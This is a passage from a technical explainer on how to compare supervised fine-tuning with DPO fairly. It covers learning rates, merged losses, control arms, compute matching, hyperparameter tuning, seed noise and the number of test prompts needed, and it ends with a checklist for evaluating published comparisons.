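Lowering the learning rate during SFT improved Llama's AlpacaEval 2 score by half a point after SFT and by two points after DPO. For Mistral, the gains were one point and six points. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary SFT loss, which does not limit how much the model changes. SFT at the usual learning rate may damage abilities from pre-training that DPO could otherwise use.

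The evidence for this explanation is limited. Wang and colleagues trained the lower-rate models themselves but took the others from public releases, so the training runs may have differed in other ways. The benefit also depended on the method used in the second stage. With SimPO in place of DPO, the lower rate raised Llama's AlpacaEval 2 score from 23.5 to 28.5 but reduced Mistral's Arena-Hard score from 22.6 to 14.9.

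The best SFT rate probably also depends on the starting model and the data. The Olmo 3 rerun used a rate 16 times as high as the lower rate for Llama, on a much larger and broader dataset. Developers should therefore judge SFT settings by the scores after DPO. If a comparison uses a poor SFT rate, the gain from DPO can also look larger or smaller than it would with a better rate.

### Merging the two stages

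If SFT and DPO supply different things, one loss might include both. Yin and colleagues proposed adaptive preference optimisation (APO), with the loss

L = α · L_DPO + (1 − α) · L_SFT

where α is the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to each token of the chosen answer. When the chosen answer is unlikely, α is small and most of the weight is on the SFT loss. As the answer becomes more likely, the weight moves to the DPO loss, so a single run passes gradually from one stage to the other.

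Each loss's influence depends on the size of its gradient as well as its weight. Suppose the DPO loss has a weight α of 0.8, the SFT loss has a weight of 0.2, β is 0.1, and the factor that DPO's gradient applies to the pair is 0.5. The DPO term then pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up with a strength of 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.04, and the SFT term with a strength of 0.2. SFT has the larger effect on that answer, although DPO has four times the weight. If the software averages the SFT loss over 200 tokens instead of summing it, the SFT push falls to 0.001 and DPO dominates. How quickly training shifts from SFT to DPO therefore depends on details that the formula leaves out, such as this averaging.

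On average across the six code models, APO scored lower than SFT on correct code (15.5 compared with 16.9) and well-structured code (12.4 compared with 14.5). It scored higher than SFT followed by DPO on efficient code (13.4 compared with 12.5) and concise code (12.6 compared with 12.0). Three of APO's six efficiency scores should be read with some caution, because they aren't multiples of 0.2 per cent, the smallest possible step with 500 problems. Training with APO took about as long as DPO alone and much less time than SFT followed by DPO.

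ORPO is another merged loss. Its preference term compares the two answers' odds, meaning each answer's probability divided by one minus that probability. In results that Wang and colleagues reproduce from an earlier study, ORPO scored 14.7 on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama and 12.2 with Mistral, while R-DPO, a version of DPO that corrects for length, scored 17.4 and 17.6. KTO scored lower than ORPO with Llama but higher with Mistral, so the ranking depended on the model.

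### Whether the second stage is only more training

A DPO stage adds gradient steps and another pass over prompts the model has already trained on, usually at a low learning rate. Any of these might raise a score even if the rejected answers contribute nothing. The most direct way to test this is to replace the DPO stage with more SFT that uses the same amount of computation.

In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran this test on models that learn to reason with Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true. The model translates a problem into formal statements, sends them to Z3, corrects any errors and then answers. For SFT, the researchers kept a teacher model's attempts that reached the right answer with sound formal support. For DPO, they paired such attempts with ones that failed or had weaker support.

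They tested Qwen models of three sizes on 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, with four attempts at each problem.

| Model | Training | Attempts correct | At least one of four correct | All four correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | None | 85.6% | 97.0% | 64.1% |
| 4B | SFT | 96.0% | 99.5% | 89.2% |
| 4B | SFT, then DPO | 97.0% | 99.8% | 91.7% |
| 9B | None | 94.8% | 99.4% | 85.8% |
| 9B | SFT | 97.2% | 99.7% | 92.3% |
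| 9B | SFT, then DPO | 97.7% | 99.8% | 93.4% |
| 27B | None | 99.1% | 99.8% | 97.7% |
| 27B | SFT | 98.9% | 99.9% | 97.1% |
| 27B | SFT, then DPO | 99.5% | 100.0% | 98.6% |

DPO made the models more reliable but didn't let them solve many new problems. It raised the share of problems with four correct attempts by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points, and the share with at least one correct attempt by no more than 0.3. The latter was already close to 100 per cent, so it had little room to rise. If each benchmark counts equally, the 4B model's reliability gain falls from 2.5 points to 0.8.

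Ganguly and colleagues ran the test with extra SFT on the 4B model, using 1,000 problems from five harder benchmarks.

| Training | Attempts correct | At least one of four correct | All four correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.5% | 71.5% | 40.9% |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3% | 71.8% | 43.9% |
| SFT, then more SFT | 59.1% | 70.0% | 44.0% |

More SFT improved reliability as much as DPO did, so the reliability gain on these problems did not require rejected answers or a preference loss. DPO kept a small lead in the other two columns. Its lead in problems solved at least once was 18 out of 1,000, which could be due to chance.

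More SFT isn't always a substitute for DPO. DPO improved Olmo 3 even though SFT on the same chosen answers lowered its scores, so extra training alone can't explain the gain. The model had already trained on millions of answers from strong models, so it may have had little left to gain from imitating more of them. Ganguly and colleagues' 4B model had more to learn from its SFT examples. It still failed on many of the harder problems, and they had checked the examples for correct answers and sound formal support.

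## Designing a comparison that isolates the method

Ganguly and colleagues' run with extra SFT tested whether any further training would have produced DPO's gains. Other explanations need their own controls. Six training runs, or arms, could supply most of these controls, using the same preference pairs and starting model.

### Six arms on one set of pairs

The starting model should already be able to answer prompts. Sharma and colleagues point out that, ideally, one copy of a base model would be trained with SFT on every prompt and another with DPO on every prompt, but DPO usually needs some SFT first. Starting from a model that has had general SFT avoids this problem. The SFT arms measure the effect of a further round of SFT, so they can't show what SFT does to a base model.

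| Arm | Training |
|---|---|
| SFT-chosen | SFT on the chosen answers |
| SFT-rejected | SFT on the rejected answers |
| DPO | DPO on the pairs |
| DPO-shuffled | DPO on the same pairs, with a coin toss deciding which answer counts as chosen |
| SFT→DPO | SFT on the chosen answers, then DPO on the pairs |
| SFT→SFT | SFT on the chosen answers, then as many further SFT steps as the DPO stage of SFT→DPO |

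Six contrasts between these arms are useful.

| Contrast | What a difference shows | What the contrast leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SFT-chosen and SFT-rejected | The two sets of answers teach different things when imitated | Which feature of the answers matters |
| DPO and SFT-chosen | The two recipes give different results from the same prompts and chosen answers | Whether the cause is the rejected answers, the loss or the size of the change |
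| DPO and DPO-shuffled | The preference labels matter | Which feature the labels track, such as quality or length |
| SFT→DPO and SFT-chosen | Adding DPO changes the SFT model | Whether more SFT would do the same |
| SFT→DPO and SFT→SFT | DPO does something that more SFT doesn't | Whether the cause is the rejected answers or the loss |
| SFT→DPO and DPO | SFT on the chosen answers affects what DPO does | Whether the cause is the extra training or the new reference model |

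Feng and Yang used three of these arms (SFT, DPO and the two in sequence), so they had no control for the labels or for extra training. Geng and colleagues came closer, adding DPO with reversed labels and DPO on pairs with no difference to learn.

SFT-rejected, which trains the model to imitate the worse answers, shows what imitating this kind of text does regardless of the preference labels. If SFT-chosen and SFT-rejected both shorten the model's replies, the likely cause is that the whole dataset has short answers. The difference between these two arms also predicts the direction in which DPO should change the model. In the experiment on headings, SFT on answers with three headings gave a higher average number of headings than SFT on answers with two. Both averages were below the starting model's, but DPO raised the number, as the difference between them predicted.

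DPO-shuffled uses the same text, loss and settings as DPO, but its labels are random, so they contain no consistent preference. If answers grow longer in both arms, the labels can't be the whole cause. A model can memorise random labels over several passes, so it is safer to redraw them each time a pair comes up. Shuffling also changes the course of training. The DPO weight w falls as the model learns real labels but stays near 0.5 when there is nothing to learn, so the shuffled run keeps getting large updates in conflicting directions.

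The choice of pairs can favour one method, so the experiment should also be run on data that suit SFT. Pairs with opposite stances, like those Bhatia and colleagues generated, would make SFT-rejected more informative because either answer is reasonable to imitate.

### Giving SFT the rejected answers

None of the six arms gives SFT the information that a rejected answer is worse. SFT-rejected raises the probability of those answers. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) includes two SFT baselines, one trained on the chosen half of the pairs and one on both halves, and the second also raises the probability of the rejected answers.

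An unlikelihood term comes closer. It adds −log(1 − π(y⁻|x)) to the SFT loss, which penalises the model for giving the rejected answer a high probability. The gradient of this term is

[π(y⁻|x) / (1 − π(y⁻|x))] · ∇log π(y⁻|x)

For a 200-token answer with a probability of 4 × 10⁻²⁰, the factor in brackets is practically zero, so the term has almost no effect. Researchers can instead use the typical probability of the answer's tokens. If that is 0.8, the factor is 4, and it falls to 0.25 when training lowers that probability to 0.2. The push against the rejected answer therefore weakens as the answer becomes unlikely, whereas in DPO it weakens as the margin over the reference grows.

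Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, prove that an existing method, ASFT, uses this kind of loss, a weighted sum of likelihood and unlikelihood. After the same SFT stage, ASFT scored 16.4 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) and DPO scored 23.4 per cent. They then added a β setting to ASFT and report that the tuned version matched DPO. The first result alone could have led a researcher to credit DPO's loss with a lead that came partly from tuning.

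The opposite control removes the rejected answers from DPO, as Lin and Han did with Reward-SFT. Comparing the four losses roughly separates the effect of the information from the effect of the reference model.

| | Chosen answers only | Chosen and rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| No reference model | SFT | SFT with unlikelihood |
| Reference model in the loss | Reward-SFT | DPO |

DPO's advantage should appear with both losses in the right-hand column if it came from the rejected answers, and with both losses in the bottom row if it came from the reference model. The comparison doesn't separate these two causes exactly, because DPO compares the two answers directly, while the unlikelihood loss treats them one at a time.

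A KL penalty can also give SFT a reference model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tried this on models deliberately given biases, such as age and race bias, for research. DPO had preserved the models' knowledge of the subject better than SFT, possibly because DPO implicitly restrains the model from moving far from its reference model. Adding the penalty to SFT changed the knowledge score by between −0.009 and 0.015, whereas DPO raised it by 0.09 to 0.12. This is evidence against the simplest version of the paper's hypothesis, but the test used only one penalty strength.

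SFT could learn from the preference labels in other ways if its prompts contained more information. A prompt could contain both answers and an instruction to pick the better one, with "the first" or "the second" as the target. This gives SFT everything in the preference pair, but it trains the model to judge answers, which might not improve the answers it writes. A prompt could instead contain the rejected answer and an instruction to write a better one, but the model would then practise revising, and at test time it would have no draft to revise. A third option is to put the word "good" or "bad" before each training answer and use "good" in the test prompts. All the other arms would then need the same word in their test prompts.

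### Examples, steps and compute

An SFT run and a DPO run that use the same preference pairs and batch size still differ in how much compute they use. Suppose computing an answer's probability takes one unit of work and computing the gradient takes about two more. SFT-chosen, which trains only on the chosen answer, therefore uses about three units per pair. DPO uses about eight: three for each of the two answers, plus one more per answer to compute its probability under the reference model.

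| Matched on | SFT-chosen | DPO | Left unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs and steps | 1 pass, 313 steps | 1 pass, 313 steps | DPO processes twice as many answers |
| Answers processed | 2 passes, 625 steps | 1 pass, 313 steps | SFT takes twice as many steps |
| Compute | 2.7 passes, 833 steps | 1 pass, 313 steps | SFT takes 2.7 times as many steps |

Researchers can match preference pairs and training steps to compare the methods on the same data, or match compute to compare them under a developer's fixed budget. Neither choice ensures that the two models move equally far from the starting model. Training determines that distance once researchers have set the data, the number of steps and the learning rate, so they can equalise it only by letting one of the other matched quantities differ.

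The learning rate schedule also complicates matching steps, because most runs lower the rate gradually and longer runs lower it more slowly. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) compared runs of about 187,000 and 233,000 steps with the same settings and 20 seeds each. The longer runs seemed to improve more slowly throughout, but the final median errors were almost the same, at 22.6 and 22.7 per cent. A checkpoint from the middle of a long SFT run is therefore not equivalent to the end of a short one. In the second stage of SFT→SFT, the learning rate should restart and fall as it does in the DPO stage of SFT→DPO.

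### Tuning both methods fairly

A fair comparison tunes the learning rate separately for each method, since DPO often becomes unstable at rates that suit SFT. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) searched for the best settings for each and chose learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁶ for SFT and 10⁻⁷ for DPO, with three passes each. When it varied SFT training from one to five passes, scores stayed between 0.38 and 0.42 for one model and between 0.50 and 0.52 for the other, so too few SFT passes were unlikely to explain DPO's gains.

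Other areas of machine learning show how much poor tuning can distort a comparison. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) retested ten forms of LoRA and found that the original often performed as well as its successors. It concluded that badly chosen learning rates had given "a false sense" of progress. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) found that careful tuning removed most of the speed advantage claimed for newer optimisers.

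The number of settings researchers try for each method also affects the comparison. Suppose half of a method's possible settings score 50 and half score 60. One random try averages 55, and the best of four averages 59.4, so the same method can appear more than four points better just because researchers tried more settings. *Show Your Work* (2019) recommends reporting the expected best score for each number of tries, which researchers can calculate from a random search they have already run.

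DPO has an additional setting to tune, β, which interacts with the learning rate. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) explains that β multiplies both the margin and the gradient, so changing it also changes the strength of each update. Optimisers that rescale gradients, such as Adam, can offset part of this effect. Researchers should tune the two settings together, as Gorbatovski and colleagues did with at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method.

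That makes at least 24 runs, and SFT should get the same number, perhaps with different learning rates and numbers of passes over the data. The extra setting can be a handicap when there are few tries. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) found that tuning only the learning rate gave better average results on classification tasks until the budget reached about 16 tries. After that, tuning more settings did better on some of the tasks.

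The data used to choose hyperparameters should be separate from the final test data. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried five weights for an SFT term added to DPO and kept 0.03, which scored best on AlpacaEval 2. Many baselines are tuned less carefully than this, but a score on the same benchmark used to choose the setting will tend to be too high.

### Behaviour along the curve of distance

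Even with fair tuning, one finished model per method shows only one point on that method's trade-off. Researchers can learn more by saving checkpoints throughout training, at several learning rates and values of β, and plotting each behaviour against KL divergence from the starting model. They can then compare SFT and DPO at the KL values both methods reach. Shenfeld and colleagues compared SFT and reinforcement learning in a similar way. They trained dozens of models with each method on the same prompts, then compared the best performance on old tasks at each level of performance on the new one.

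Researchers should measure every arm's KL divergence from the starting model. In the SFT→DPO arm, the reference model has already been through SFT, so divergence from that reference would leave out the changes SFT made.

Two models with equal KL can still differ in other ways, such as how much they forget. *Retaining by Doing* found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting, and a larger KL didn't always come with more forgetting. The margin can't replace KL as a measure of change, because it can keep growing after KL levels off. Across eight DPO runs with different seeds, *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found that KL per token averaged 0.057 when the margin reached 3, 0.083 when it reached 5, and still 0.082 when it reached about 7. KL was measured on answers to a single task, so the models may have moved further on others.

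In the same paper, the final model's margin on the same 20 pairs was 7.5 when the software stored the weights in a 4-bit format and 3.0 when it stored them in a 16-bit format. Measurements of all arms therefore need to use the same software and number format.

Comparing DPO and SFT at equal KL can also hide a real benefit. If DPO preserves old skills because it moves the model less, the two methods will look alike in this comparison, even though DPO is safer in practice. Researchers should therefore report results for the tuned models, which help developers choose a method, as well as the curves, which show whether the two methods move a model in different directions.

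### Seeds, prompts and judges

Repeat runs with different seeds set a noise floor, which matters because SFT and DPO runs can differ little more than reruns of one recipe. Chen and colleagues prove that if two recipes are really equivalent, the chance that n runs of each fall into completely separate ranges is at most

2 · n! · n! / (2n)!

That is 1 in 10 for three runs and 1 in 126 for five. Testing six contrasts raises the chance of a false alarm, so each needs a threshold of about 1 in 120 to keep the overall risk at 5 per cent, and five runs per arm are just enough to meet it. Many published rankings don't correct for this. When *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public comparison of models, a third of the gaps between adjacent models were no longer significant after correction.

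*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes between noise from variation in a model's answers to the same question and noise from the choice of questions. Rerunning a fixed test with different seeds doesn't measure the second kind, because every run uses the same questions.

The test prompts should include some unlike the training data, since a method may do well only on familiar requests. Results can also depend heavily on who wrote the prompts. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* compares a baseline with a model trained with expert data in both stages. The first expert team's assessor preferred the expert-data model on 64 per cent of that team's own prompts, but on only 21 per cent of the other teams' prompts.

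The judge should be a model that neither labelled the preference pairs nor wrote the chosen answers, since either role could bias it. A useful check from *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) is to give the scorer two sets of answers from the same model. If the scores differ, the scoring procedure is at fault. The paper also tests for equivalence. To claim that two methods perform equally well, researchers choose beforehand a gap too small to matter, say three points, and then show that the uncertainty range for the difference lies within it. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, because a small test would usually find none even if one existed.

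Adjusting for answer length can reverse a ranking. In experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues, ORPO's alignment loss scored 24.1 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 with length adjustment, against 23.4 for DPO. Without the adjustment, it scored 17.8 against DPO's 20.0. Both gaps are small compared with their uncertainty. Researchers should report both scores and the average answer length for each arm, because the method itself may lengthen answers.

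### How many prompts are enough

Suppose SFT succeeds on 60 per cent of prompts and DPO on 65 per cent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of prompts needed to detect such a gap. In simplified form it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V / δ²

where δ is the gap and V is the variance of the difference between the two scores on a prompt. The value 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap (the "power"). If each arm answers its own random set of prompts, V is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.4675. With δ at 0.05, each arm needs about 1,470 prompts.

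Giving both arms the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed, because a hard prompt tends to lower both scores and the shared difficulty cancels in the difference between them. Across many tests, Wang found that V for paired scores is roughly p(1 − p), where p is a model's success rate. Here V is about 0.24, so about 750 prompts are enough. The rule comes from tests that mark answers correct or incorrect, so it may not hold for scores from a judge.

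Sampling several answers per prompt further reduces the number of prompts needed. If 0.16 of the 0.24 came from variation between answers to the same prompt, sampling four answers per prompt from each model would cut that part to 0.04. V would then be 0.12, and about 380 prompts would be enough.

Ganguly and colleagues' paired counts show how sensitive this approach can be. Their 4B models before and after DPO both solved 7,213 problems at least once. The DPO model solved 25 that the SFT model didn't, and the SFT model solved 8 that the DPO model didn't. If either model had been equally likely to be the one that solved each of these 33 problems, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 200 times. The gap is only 0.2 percentage points, so it can make little practical difference even if it is statistically clear.

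All these calculations assume independent prompts. Ten paraphrases of a question, or ten questions about one passage, contain less information than ten unrelated questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error. Detecting the same gap would then take about nine times as many questions.

More prompts can't compensate for too few training runs. If scores vary between reruns of the same recipe with a standard deviation of 2 points, the gap between two single runs, one per arm, has a standard deviation of 2.8 points from seed noise alone. A test on the 750 paired prompts would then detect the 5-point gap only about a third of the time, instead of 80 per cent.

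### A checklist for published comparisons

- Did SFT and DPO start from the same model, and what fine-tuning had it already had?
- Who wrote the chosen and rejected answers, and who labelled them? Did a stronger model contribute to only one method's data?
- Is there a control for the rejected answers or the labels, such as shuffled labels or an unlikelihood term?
- If DPO followed SFT, did another model get the same amount of extra SFT?
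- How many learning rates and other settings did the researchers try for each method, and did they choose them on separate data?
- How far did each model move from the starting point, and does the difference remain at equal distance?
- Is the gap larger than the spread between seeds, and are there enough independent test prompts to detect it?
- Did the judge also label or write the training data, and does the result hold after adjusting for length?
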